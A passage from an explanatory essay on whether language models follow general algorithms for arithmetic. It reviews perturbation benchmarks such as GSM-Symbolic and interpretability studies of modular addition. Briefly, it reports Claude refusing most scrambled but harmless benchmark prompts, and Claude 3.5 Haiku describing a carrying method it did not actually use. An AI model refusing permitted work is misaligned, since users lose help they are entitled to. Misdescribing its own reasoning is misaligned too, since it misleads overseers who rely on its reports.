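A third model, Llama-3-8B, writes three digits at a time and got the three-digit sums in the table almost entirely right. Six-digit sums provide another test of the rule, because the model has to write the first three digits before the last three. The rule predicts errors when a carry starts in the tens, passes through the hundreds and reaches the thousands, as in 111,382 + 111,634. The thousands digit was much less accurate on such sums than on sums where the carry started in the hundreds. But the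 team did not test six-digit sums whose hundreds digits add up to 9 with no carry arriving from the tens. A model that always assumed no carry into the thousands when the hundreds digits add up to 9 would have shown the same pattern.

All three are small models from 2023 and 2024, and Baeumel and colleagues leave open whether larger models look further ahead. The results therefore don't show how well current systems add.

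### Rules fitted after the failure

The objection to the original rule also applies to any rival, because many rules still fit once we count the network's failures along with its correct answers. For example, we could make the shared-word rule match BERT's 39 per cent on sentences with "and" by adding an exception for certain verbs or, equally well, for certain nouns. We would have designed both versions to fit the results, so the results are not evidence for one over the other.

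Only new inputs on which the patched rules disagree can separate them, so a rival rule has to predict failures that nobody used to construct it. The shared-word rule passed such a test when McCoy and colleagues tried BERT on comparisons written by other researchers, such as whether "the cat is not nastier than the dog" implies "the dog is not nastier than the cat". These sentences differed from those in HANS in both construction and vocabulary. Where the shared-word rule gave the wrong answer, BERT scored only 28 per cent on short sentences and 26 per cent on long ones. Training on examples like those in HANS raised the scores to 73 and 33 per cent, so the failures on HANS and on the comparisons probably shared part of their cause.

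The one-digit rule has similar support. Baeumel and colleagues inferred it from which digits of the answer they could read in the models' internal activity during sums of two numbers. They then used it to predict errors on longer lists of numbers and in a model that writes several digits at once. In the logic puzzles, if the model relied on the number of rules, its accuracy should fall on a balanced set, and it did. The idea of stored fragments is harder to test this way, because almost any error could come from a missing fragment unless someone first specifies which fragments the network has.

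The same demand applies to people who defend the original rule. Someone who says a network uses schoolbook addition but lacks memory or precision has also added an exception to explain its errors. That explanation has to predict which new sums the network will get wrong.

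## What do altered versions of mathematics benchmarks show?

One way to predict a network's errors is to change a problem it already solves. If the change doesn't affect the solution, a solver that follows the general procedure should also get the new version right. A *perturbation study* makes many such changes to existing problems and measures the effect on accuracy.

Suppose the problem is "Maria buys 3 pens at $2 each and a notebook for $5. How much does she spend?" The answer is $11. The table lists some ways to change the problem.

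| Change | Same steps? | What becomes harder |
|---|---|---|
| Maria becomes Ahmed | yes | nothing |
| 3 pens become 4 | yes | nothing, though the answer changes |
| 3 pens become 387 | yes | the arithmetic |
| Add "two of the pens are blue" | yes | deciding what matters |
| Add "bills over $10 get 10 per cent off" | no | there is another step |

A solver that applied the general procedure without mistakes would get all five versions right. One that made occasional mistakes should do as well on the first two as on the original benchmark, and somewhat worse on the others. A drop on the first two is therefore stronger evidence against the claim that a network follows the general procedure than a larger drop on the last.

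### A hundred problems in fifty versions

The best-known study of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). It starts from GSM8K, a public collection of school word problems that need only basic arithmetic. Questions from public tests, or close copies of them, can end up in a model's training data. This is called *contamination*, and it means the model may reproduce a memorized answer instead of working it out.

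The team turned 100 questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled each template in 50 ways to make 50 tests of 100 questions. They ran 25 models on these tests, from small ones with about 2 billion weights to OpenAI's o1-preview. They gave each model eight worked examples before each question and required it to reason step by step.

By the team's count, 21 of the 25 models did better on the original questions than on a typical altered set. Scores stayed close to the original when only the names changed, but fell further and varied more when the numbers changed. The same model's score also varied across altered sets, by more than 12 percentage points for Gemma 2 9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini.

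Chance alone would produce the spread in Gemma's scores. If a model had a 79 per cent chance of solving each question, its scores on tests of 100 questions would have a standard deviation of about 4 points, and Gemma's had a standard deviation of 3.

Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that this is the wrong comparison. They argue that a solver should get every renamed version of a question right if it understands the question and every version wrong if it doesn't, so renaming should produce almost no spread in scores. Gemma 2 9B solved some questions in their original form but failed on some renamed versions of them. This is a better argument than the one from total scores, because it follows individual questions. The failures rule out a general procedure that never makes errors, but a general procedure that makes occasional errors would also fail on some renamed questions.

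### Extra clauses and irrelevant ones

The team then made the problems harder by adding clauses. One question asks the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. The answer is $31. One added clause lowers the rate to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which changes the answer to $24. A second takes 25 per cent off bills over $10, which changes it to $18.

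Each question in another set contained a statement that sounds relevant but does not affect the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | One clause added | Two clauses added | Irrelevant statement added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
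| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that accuracy falls faster than the number of steps grows, which they take as evidence against formal reasoning. If a model were equally likely to make a mistake at each step, every extra step would multiply its accuracy by the same factor. Gemma kept 86 per cent of its accuracy when one clause was added, but only 61 per cent of the remaining accuracy when a second was added. However, the researchers also say that an added clause may not add exactly one step. The discount in the phone question, for example, requires both a comparison and a calculation. Not every model declined, either. o1-preview did about as well with two extra clauses as with none.

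The irrelevant statements lowered accuracy much more. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He picked 190 in total, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. In another, a shopper wants to know what to pay now, and the irrelevant statement is that prices were 10 per cent lower last year. The correct total is $291, but o1-preview took off 10 per cent and answered $261.90.

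These wrong answers are more informative than the drop in accuracy, because a model that turns every numerical statement into an operation should answer exactly 185, while an ordinary slip in addition could produce almost any number. The team says such errors were common but gives only examples, not a count of how many wrong answers fit the rule. Some of the questions are also less clear than the one about kiwis. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The team treats the donation as irrelevant, but a reader could reasonably think the question is about the food that is left.

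Worked examples did little to help the models ignore these statements. When shown eight other questions whose solutions correctly ignored an irrelevant statement, Llama 3 8B did no better and a Phi-3 model did slightly worse. Showing them eight solved versions of the same question, without the irrelevant statement, didn't restore their accuracy either, though it did help some models that were weaker on the ordinary problems. The team calls this notable but doesn't explain it.

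Mirzadeh and his co-authors conclude that current language models probably cannot reason logically and instead try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data. The kiwi errors support a narrower conclusion, because both models did every calculation correctly, including the needless one, and went wrong in deciding which calculations the problem required. Making that decision is part of solving a word problem, but a model could be bad at it and still follow a general procedure for the arithmetic.

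### Testing the drops again

In 2025, Desi Ivanova and colleagues objected to the statistics. The original test had treated a model's score on the 100 original questions as exact, although a model with a true accuracy of 80 per cent could easily score 75 or 85 on a sample of that size. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not statistically significant under Ivanova's assumptions, but they reject those assumptions.

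A larger re-evaluation followed from Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*. They ran 20 of the original models again, all with publicly available weights. For each model, they estimated whether being an altered version changes the odds of a correct answer, while allowing each of the 100 templates its own difficulty. If *p* is the probability of a correct answer to a question from template *j*, then

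$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b_j + c\,v$$

Here *b*ⱼ reflects how easy the template is, *v* is 0 for the original question and 1 for an altered one, and *c* is the effect of the alteration. Repeating the estimate on 2,000 random resamplings of the templates showed how much *c* could vary by chance.

The change was statistically significant for only 8 of the 20 models. About one false alarm is expected in 20 tests, and after a correction for this, only the change for Microsoft's phi-2 was still significant. Its score fell from 60 to 39.7 per cent.

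This doesn't show that the other models were unaffected. With only 100 original questions, the test can easily miss a drop of a few points, and accuracy fell for 19 of the 20 models. If each model had been equally likely to go up or down, independently of the rest, a result this lopsided would occur about once in 50,000 times. But the models all answered the same questions. If the 100 originals happened to be slightly easier than their altered versions, most models would do worse on the altered versions even if none had memorized anything.

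Długosz and colleagues found one such difference. The altered questions contain larger numbers than the originals, although *GSM-Symbolic* had reported no significant increase in their range. They measured the load of a question by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers written in it:

$$\gamma = \sum_{n} \log_{10} n$$

A question containing 44 and 58 has a load of about 3.4, and one containing 440 and 580 has a load of about 5.4. When the researchers accounted for this load, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

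The earlier team also checked the equations that Gemma 2 9B wrote in its solutions, and found 98.9 per cent of them correct on the original questions and 98.3 per cent on the altered ones. If a solution contains four equations, that difference would lower the share of solutions without arithmetic errors by about 2 points, but the team reported a drop of 8 points. On the questions with two added clauses, 97.1 per cent of equations were still correct, so arithmetic errors cannot account for most of the fall to 41.8 per cent.

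Długosz and her co-authors then changed how the eight models had to write their solutions. One prompt only reworded the worked examples. Another had the model list what it was given and what it had to find. Two more had the model write a short program, which a computer then ran, so the model didn't have to do the arithmetic. For four of the models, the table shows accuracy on the original questions before each arrow and on the altered questions after it.

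| Model | Usual prompt | Reworded | Structured | Simple program | Suggested cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60 → 39.7 | 45 → 37.0 | 63 → 46.0 | 63 → 66.6 | weak arithmetic |
| Gemma 2B | 19 → 12.0 | 21 → 10.9 | 12 → 14.5 | 14 → 13.4 | losing track of which number belongs to what |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69 → 61.1 | 67 → 61.5 | 72 → 71.2 | 68 → 65.8 | patterns learned from training data |
| Llama 3 8B | 55 → 47.4 | 21 → 16.6 | 16 → 13.2 | 48 → 55.1 | trouble following a format while solving |

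The diagnosis of phi-2 is fairly convincing because its drop disappeared when a computer did the arithmetic. But the size of the numbers did not fully explain its drop with the usual prompt, so either that measure is too crude or something else contributed. The diagnosis of Gemma 2B is weaker. Its drop disappeared with the structured prompt partly because it solved only 12 of the original questions with that prompt, compared with 21 with the reworded one. Gemma 2 9B's score still fell by 5.5 points with the reworded prompt, but the drop was too small to be statistically significant. Długosz and colleagues call the causes hypotheses that need checking inside the networks.

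The second study did not test questions with irrelevant statements or extra clauses, so its criticism applies to the smaller drops that *GSM-Symbolic* found with new names and numbers, not to the largest drops. The raw scores also need some caution, because Gemma 7B got 25.6 per cent of the altered questions right in the first study and 47.7 per cent in the second, possibly because the downloadable model had changed in between.

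### Newer models and new stories

Later models score only slightly lower on the questions with new names and numbers. Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models or settings in *GSM-SEM* and found that scores were on average 2.4 points lower than on GSM8K. GPT-5 lost 1.3 points and GPT-5.1, a later version, lost 5.2, both at the medium reasoning setting.

The same team wrote versions with a new story but the same numbers and answer. A question about a plague that infects people might become one about a spreading rumour. Accuracy fell by 4 points on average, compared with 1.2 for simple paraphrases. When the story, names and numbers all changed, it fell by 8.3 points.

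Part of this drop comes from how the team selected the questions. It tested each new version on three other models and discarded many of those that all three agreed on, because they might be too easy. The remaining questions are harder than a random sample of rewritten ones, and the drop grew as the team made the filter stricter.

Some rewritten questions also need more work than the originals. In one version a shopper spends all but $11 of her $1,100, and in another she has 1 per cent of her money left, so the solver has to calculate the $11. Rewriting can also make a question easier. One original asks about a month's wages without saying how many weeks to count, and models did better when a new version specified four.

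### Problems written backwards and in grids

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) scrambles the text of mathematics problems without changing the mathematics. It takes problems from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and alters them in 13 ways that a program can exactly undo. Some versions reverse the order of the words or of the letters within each word. Others write the text back and forth across a grid, or mix two problems together word by word. In nearly every case the prompt explains how to recover the original.

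| Model | Average drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52% |
| Nemotron-7B | 53% |

Claude's average is misleading because it counts refusals as wrong answers, and a refusal is almost no evidence of how Claude does mathematics. Golikov and colleagues report that Claude refused to process most of the prompts that involved rearranged symbols. They suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to get round its rules.

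The other large drops don't show where the failure occurs either. The model has to unscramble the text before it can solve the problem, so the test adds a task. Gemini got 99 per cent right when the text ran back and forth in rows, but 65 per cent when it ran up and down in columns. The mathematics was identical, so the difference must come from reading the grid. A column of single characters breaks up the model's usual tokens. Unscrambling also uses up tokens, and the test counted any answer that reached 32,000 tokens as a failure.

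Golikov and his co-authors therefore ran a test without scrambling, in which models solved several ordinary problems in a row and only the last was scored. The models with public weights, which had 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, did worse on the last problem than when they were given it alone. The three models that the team could examine still gave 10 to 16.5 per cent of their attention to the earlier problems in many of their layers while solving the last one. This resembles the spreading of attention over long lists, but the team did not show that this attention to earlier problems caused the errors.

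The results for GPT-5.4 and Gemini make it hard to argue that language models in general fail on problems that look unfamiliar. Newer flagship models have since replaced both.

### When the familiar solution is wrong

The changes described so far mostly leave the method of solution intact. *MATH-Perturb* (2025), by Kaixuan Huang and colleagues, includes small edits of that kind and others that make the original method fail. The team rewrote 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, in both ways. On the versions that need a new method, OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 16 points lower than on the originals. Some models applied the original method without checking whether it still worked. The new versions can also be harder, so the size of the drop is weak evidence by itself. An answer that the old method would produce is better evidence, for the same reason as the 185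 kiwis.

*MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) takes calculations from GSM8K and changes the meaning of the digits or operators, for instance by making "+" mean multiplication. In one variant, the solver reads every number backwards, does the calculation, and then reverses the result. For example, 123 + 10 becomes 321 + 1, which is 322, so the answer is 223. A model that uses ordinary arithmetic instead will answer 133.

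Some questions have the same answer under the altered rules as under the ordinary ones. If the digits 1 and 2 are swapped, 123 + 10 becomes 213 + 20, which is 233, and swapping the digits back gives 133, the ordinary answer. About 20 per cent of the questions are like this, so a model that ignored the new rules would still score about 20 per cent.

GPT-5 got 83.7 per cent right when the prompt contained only the new rule, 87.2 per cent when it contained only 512 solved examples, and 96.4 per cent when it contained both. Its weights were the same throughout, so many of its errors when given only the rule probably came from misinterpreting the rule rather than being unable to apply it. Smaller models did worse, and often reverted to ordinary arithmetic when they had only a few examples to learn from.

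Swapping the meanings of digits, such as 1 and 2, comes close to testing whether a network's addition depends on the familiar digits. The schoolbook procedure works equally well whatever symbols stand for the ten digits, so a network that follows it needs only the new meanings. But 1 and 2 keep their strong associations from ordinary text, which the model also has to suppress. Symbols with no numerical meaning would remove that difficulty, although the model would still have to translate them.

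### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Changing the size of a problem led to a public argument in June 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, several of whom had worked on *GSM-Symbolic*, published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested models that write out long reasoning before answering, using four puzzles that can grow without any change in the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes

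$$2^n - 1$$

moves. In another puzzle, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat under restrictions on who may be left with whom.

The models solved small puzzles but none beyond a certain size. Close to that size, they began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not prevent this failure. The team took these results as evidence that the models had not acquired general problem-solving procedures.

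Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which named Anthropic's Claude Opus as a co-author. He pointed out that the models had to list every move, and fifteen disks take 32,767 moves. At ten tokens a move, the list would need over 300,000 tokens, but the test allowed only 64,000. Lawsen reported that models could write a short program to print the solution. He also noted that the river puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three have no solution, yet the test scored the models as having failed them.

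Both objections are correct, but they don't explain all the failures. A ten-disk tower takes 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens on the same assumption, which is within the limit, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet often made its first error around move 100. It also failed at the river puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves, although it was nearly perfect on the five-disk tower, which takes 31.

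A collapse in accuracy on larger puzzles is still poor evidence against a general procedure, because slips build up over many moves, as they do in long multiplications. With a 1 per cent chance of a slip at each move, a model would finish the five-disk tower without a slip about 73 per cent of the time and the ten-disk tower almost never, and a first error around move 100 would be unsurprising. The failure on the short river puzzle is harder to explain by slips. Shojaee and her co-authors suggest that the model had seen few examples because larger river puzzles are rare on the web. The river puzzle also requires a search for safe moves, while the tower follows a simple repeating pattern. Writing a correct program for a puzzle doesn't show that a model uses a general procedure either, because the model may not follow that algorithm when it lists the moves itself.

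### Separating the causes

A drop in accuracy has several possible causes, and each predicts a different pattern of errors.

| Possible cause | Where accuracy should fall | What else we should see |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | on versions with a new answer, even when the numbers are small | the original answer given to an altered question |
| Arithmetic load | on versions with larger numbers or more calculations | recovery when a computer does the arithmetic |
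| Unfamiliar format | on all problems in that format, including unaltered ones | recovery when the problem returns to its usual form |
| Distraction | on versions with irrelevant statements | wrong answers that use the irrelevant number |

In *GSM-Symbolic*, changing the numbers in a problem lowered accuracy more than changing the names. Contamination would explain this, because a memorized answer is still right after Maria becomes Ahmed but wrong after 3 pens become 4. Harder arithmetic would explain it equally well if the new numbers are larger. Testing models on new numbers of the same size as the old ones would distinguish these explanations, because accuracy should then drop only if contamination is the cause.

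Singh and colleagues found some direct evidence that models remember answers. While checking their questions, they came across faulty versions in which the numbers had changed and the old answer was no longer right, and models sometimes gave the old answer anyway. A correct answer without any working is more ambiguous, because the model might have remembered it or computed it internally. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that some models could answer about 20 per cent of a set of GSM8K problems before writing any reasoning, and they found signs of both memory and internal computation.

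Contamination can also hide a weakness. Apple's researchers put the *GSM-Symbolic* templates and questions online, so later models may have trained on them. When a newer model loses only a point or two on those questions, it may have learned to handle new names and numbers in general, or it may just be familiar with these hundred templates. Testing it on new, unpublished templates would help distinguish these explanations.

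## Can looking inside the network settle the question?

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from a network's answers. Researchers who have the weights can also change the network's internal activity partway through a calculation and see how the answer changes. This can distinguish between two procedures even on problems where both give the right answer.

### Copying a carry

The interchange interventions that tested the same-relation network can also test an adder. If a proposed algorithm specifies what an internal state represents, it also predicts how the answer should change when we replace that state with the one from another run.

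Suppose a network correctly adds 457 and 248 to get 705, and some of its units seem to hold the carry into the tens column, which is 1 because 7 and 8 make 15. In 451 + 242 = 693, nothing carries. We run the network on 451 + 242, record the activity of those units, and copy it into the run on 457 + 248.

| Answer after the swap | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 695 | Schoolbook addition: the tens column becomes 9 and no longer sends a carry to the hundreds |
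| 795 | Truncated adder: the tens column becomes 9, but the hundreds column works out its own carry from the original digits |
| 693 | The units hold the whole answer to the other sum |
| 705 | The network doesn't use these units, or it also gets the carry from somewhere else |

The swap can distinguish these two adders without using any sums with long carries, even though ordinary answers to three-digit sums can't. To do the swap, we first need a hypothesis about the algorithm and a guess about where in the network its variables are.

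### Adding by rotation

Some of the most detailed work of this kind is on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, where the numbers run from 0 to 112 and 100 + 50 gives 37. They used 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible problems for training, and the network reached nearly 100 per cent accuracy when tested on all the others. This leaves little doubt about which function the network computes, but many different algorithms could compute it.

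Nanda and colleagues found neither digits nor carries. The network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. As *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out, the wrapping then takes care of itself, because a turn of 370 degrees ends in the same place as a turn of 10. For a whole number *k*, let

$$w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

The network represents *a* by the sine and cosine of the angle α = *w*ₖ*a*, and *b* by those of the angle β = *w*ₖ*b*. It then combines them using the school formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum, such as

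$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

Finally, it gives each possible answer *c* the score

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

which is highest when *c* is correct. The network does this for five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores. One value would leave very little margin for error. With *k* = 14 alone, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, against 1 for the correct answer. With all five values weighted equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the wrong one about 1.4.

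The team tested this account by deleting or replacing parts of the network's activity. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output made the network clearly worse. Deleting everything except those frequencies reduced its error measure by 70 per cent, so the activity that the account leaves out was slightly harming performance. Replacing 433 of the 512 hidden units with the trigonometric formulas had no effect on accuracy.

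The network's training history also complicates using failures as evidence. Early in training, it got every training problem right and did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new problems rose sharply, a delayed improvement called *grokking*. By tracking the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues found that the rotation method had formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes. The sharp rise came later, as training removed the memorized answers. Someone who tested the network after 9,000 passes would have concluded that it had only memorized its training problems, although the general method had mostly formed by then.

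### One method or two?

Similar networks may use a different method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59. They call the rotation method the Clock and describe a second method, the Pizza, which also places the numbers on a circle but then takes the midpoint between the two being added.

An ordinary clock face shows why the midpoint is useful. The midpoint between 1 and 3 lies on the line from the centre to 2, and so does the midpoint between 12 and 4. Both pairs add up to 4 on the clock. Every pair with the same sum has its midpoint on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is on. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock. The pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 both have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums are different.

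This weakness affects the scores that the network gives to possible answers:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

$$\text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor shrinks towards zero as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. A Pizza network can still answer every problem correctly by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one circle needn't be opposite on another.

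Zhong and colleagues compared two perfectly accurate networks, and induced errors by removing all but one of the circles from each network's number embeddings. The first network's accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent, and to zero for certain differences between the two input numbers, as expected if it used the Pizza method. The second network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. With one circle left, the Pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in the first network's output scores, and the Clock formula for about 75 per cent.

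A network was more likely to use the Clock if its attention could vary with the input, and the Pizza if its attention was fixed. But both methods require the numbers to lie on circles, and only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers and 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers arranged them that way. Many networks therefore reached perfect accuracy by methods that Zhong and colleagues did not work out.

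Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are separate methods in practice. They downloaded the same two networks and examined the inputs to the hidden units, grouped by frequency. In both networks, two dimensions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation, and the points filled a disc, as expected if the network adds the positions of the two numbers. This sum is twice the Pizza's midpoint. They conclude that both networks implement the same algorithm and that the Clock, though possible in theory, doesn't arise naturally.

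The two teams agree on the answers and have access to every weight, but they relied on different evidence. Zhong and colleagues looked mainly at the final scores, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues looked mainly at an earlier stage. However, part of the dispute is over how much two procedures must differ to count as two algorithms, and more measurements may not settle that.

### Heuristics and trigonometry in language models

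Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the parts of four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-J, that do arithmetic. They ran a model on "226 − 68 =", replaced the activity of one component with its activity on another problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how much the probabilities of the two answers changed. Few attention heads mattered, and those mostly copied the numbers and the operator to the final position. The middle and later layers then produced the answer at that position.

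When the team kept only the important components and set everything else to its average activity, the model retained 96 per cent of its performance. About 200 units in each of the later layers were enough. Many of these units responded to simple patterns. For example, one was active on subtractions with answers between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of answers in that range. The team sorted 91 per cent of the top units into such types and concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or a memorized table.

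The evidence covers only problems that the model already got right, with numbers small enough for it to read and write as single tokens, which for Llama 3 8B means up to 1,000. A unit that favours answers between 150 and 180 does not help with a twenty-digit sum. The 91 per cent figure is also generous, because a unit counted as following a rule if 60 per cent of the problems matched.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied some of the same models in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* and reached a different conclusion. They found that the models represent a number on a helix, which combines a straight line for the number's size with circles that repeat at intervals such as 10 and 100. They argue that the models add by a version of the Clock. Nikankin and colleagues had accepted earlier evidence of such repeating features, but regard the features as one part of a more complicated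 mechanism.

The two descriptions overlap. A unit that is active when both numbers are odd follows a narrow rule, and its activity also repeats every two numbers. Narrow rules can also combine into something systematic. If one rule places the answer to 226 − 68 between 150 and 159 and another gives its last digit as 8, the answer must be 158. A complete set of such rules would be an exact procedure for the numbers it covers.

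Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes this kind of split in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates the sum and another works out that it ends in 5, and together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. All three studies find partial results that are computed side by side and then combined, and none finds a carry passing from column to column. Their conclusions differ on whether the parts form one coherent method.

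### Explanations that fit only familiar inputs

An internal explanation, like a test score, can fail to hold beyond the inputs used to check it. If we tried interchange interventions on three-digit sums in a schoolbook adder with room for only eight digits, every swap would have the predicted effect, but we could not learn from the results that the adder fails at nine digits.

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman and colleagues (2023) found a related problem in trained networks. They trained transformers on tasks such as matching brackets, then replaced some of the internal representations with simpler ones that had fewer dimensions or only a few distinct values. Researchers often simplify networks this way to make them easier to understand. The simplified versions behaved much like the originals on familiar inputs but matched them less well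 on inputs that differed systematically from the training data. An explanation based on the simplified version would therefore be less reliable on unfamiliar inputs, where we most want to predict the network's failures.

The risk grows with the power of the search. Researchers often search for a variable such as a carry by training a second system on examples of what each swap should do. Geiger and colleagues warn that this system can overfit and find something that behaves like the variable only on the inputs used in the search. Testing the swaps on different kinds of input partly protects against this.

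### When every algorithm fits

Even a perfect match may mean little if we can translate the network's states into the algorithm's variables in any way we like. The translation could read the two numbers out of the network and compute the carries itself, so we would find a match with the schoolbook procedure even if the network used a different one.

Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit for the same-relation task. Like the original, it checks whether the first pair matches, but it computes the final answer directly from all four objects, and no part of it checks the second pair. We can still deduce whether the second pair matches from the first pair's result and the final answer, so a translation can define the missing check in terms of the other two parts. Under that translation, the second circuit implements the original. But the interventions become strange, because changing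 only the first pair's result requires us to override one part of the second circuit and rewrite the rule that another part follows.

Sutter and colleagues, in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this kind of reinterpretation is almost always possible. As Geiger and colleagues summarize the theorem, a network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task if we allow any translation at all, provided the network is large enough for the algorithm to fit and its layers lose almost no information. A network that adds by rotation would also implement schoolbook addition, counting up and every other way of getting the same answers. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle made similar arguments earlier against simpler definitions of implementation, and stricter causal conditions were supposed to block those arguments.

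The obvious remedy is to allow only simple translations, such as rotations and other linear ones. Geiger and colleagues say that nobody has found a variable in a pretrained large language model that requires a non-linear translation, although researchers have found such variables in small recurrent networks. But an algorithm can also stay hidden because researchers describe the network in the wrong terms. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to use a much messier method than networks that add, because researchers had analysed both with a tool suited to addition. The method looked simple with a tool suited to multiplication.

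That method uses exponents to turn multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for instance, 3² is 2 and 3⁴ is 4. To multiply 2 by 4, we add the exponents to get 6, and 3⁶ is 1, which is correct because 8 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 1. The network adds the exponents much as other networks add numbers.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and keep their broad definition of implementation. Even a strange translation gives us control over the network, because interventions have the effects the algorithm predicts. But they think some true claims of implementation don't explain much. We usually want to use an explanation to predict what a system will do with new inputs or after further training, and we have no reason to expect a translation made to fit a fixed set of inputs to support such predictions.

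They illustrate this with a child who can judge whether pairs of shapes and faces show the same relation. If the child does this by comparing the items within each pair and then comparing the results, the method should also work for arrows pointing up and down, as long as the child can tell the arrows apart. If the child fails with arrows, we should conclude that the internal state we had identified represents sameness only within a limited domain.

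Jing Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on language models in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They used interventions to locate the variables that a model relies on for a task, then predicted whether its answers to new inputs would be right by checking whether those variables appeared as expected. On out-of-distribution inputs, this method predicted correctness better than methods using internal features chosen without regard to their causal role. In one task that Geiger and colleagues mention, the model has to say whether a price lies between two others, and the new inputs give the prices in a different currency. The method used only linear translations, so its success supports the view that a simple translation can capture something the model uses beyond the original examples.

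According to this reply to the theorem, we should judge an internal explanation by how well it predicts the network's behaviour on new inputs. Looking inside the network therefore can't replace out-of-distribution testing, although it can show which new inputs are worth trying. Two very different translations might also predict the behaviour on those inputs equally well.

### Success on new inputs with unexpected features

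In *Out-of-distribution generalisation is hard*, Dimitriadis and Samothrakis (2025) describe a network that handled new inputs perfectly without the internal features they thought it needed. Each network was shown a coloured shape on a grid and had to produce a picture of the same shape shifted by five pixels. Two shapes, two colours and two directions make eight combinations, and the networks trained on four of them. On the combination least like the training examples, three standard networks got nothing right, while a network the researchers had designed for the purpose got everything right.

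This network copied pixels from the old picture to the new one, so the researchers could see where each pixel came from. It moved whole rows and columns and did not treat the shape as a separate object. The researchers had built in this tendency to make shifts easier. When they trained the same design to rotate shapes instead, it solved only some of the problems with unfamiliar combinations.

Dimitriadis and Samothrakis conclude that success on new inputs doesn't show that a network has learned to combine concepts such as shape, colour and movement. The example supports that conclusion, but it doesn't show that the network had the wrong method for shifting, because moving every row and column by five pixels works for any picture. The poor results on rotation came from separately trained copies, so they are evidence more about the limits of the design than about the procedure used by the network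 that succeeded.

### Algorithms without matching parts

Every method so far in this section looks for parts of a network that correspond to steps of an algorithm. The philosopher John Morrison thinks most networks may have no such parts. In *Algorithms for Neural Networks* (2024), he proposes that a network implements an algorithm because of how quickly it learns other tasks.

His example is a network that turns 1, 2, 3 and 4 into 4, 6, 8 and 10. It might double the number and add 2, or it might add 1 and double the result. The two algorithms agree on every input, so no out-of-distribution test could tell them apart. But they differ in how much has to change when the network learns a new function.

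| Current algorithm | To learn 4*x* + 2 | To learn 4*x* + 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2*x* + 2 | one change: multiply by 4 | two changes: multiply by 4, add 4 |
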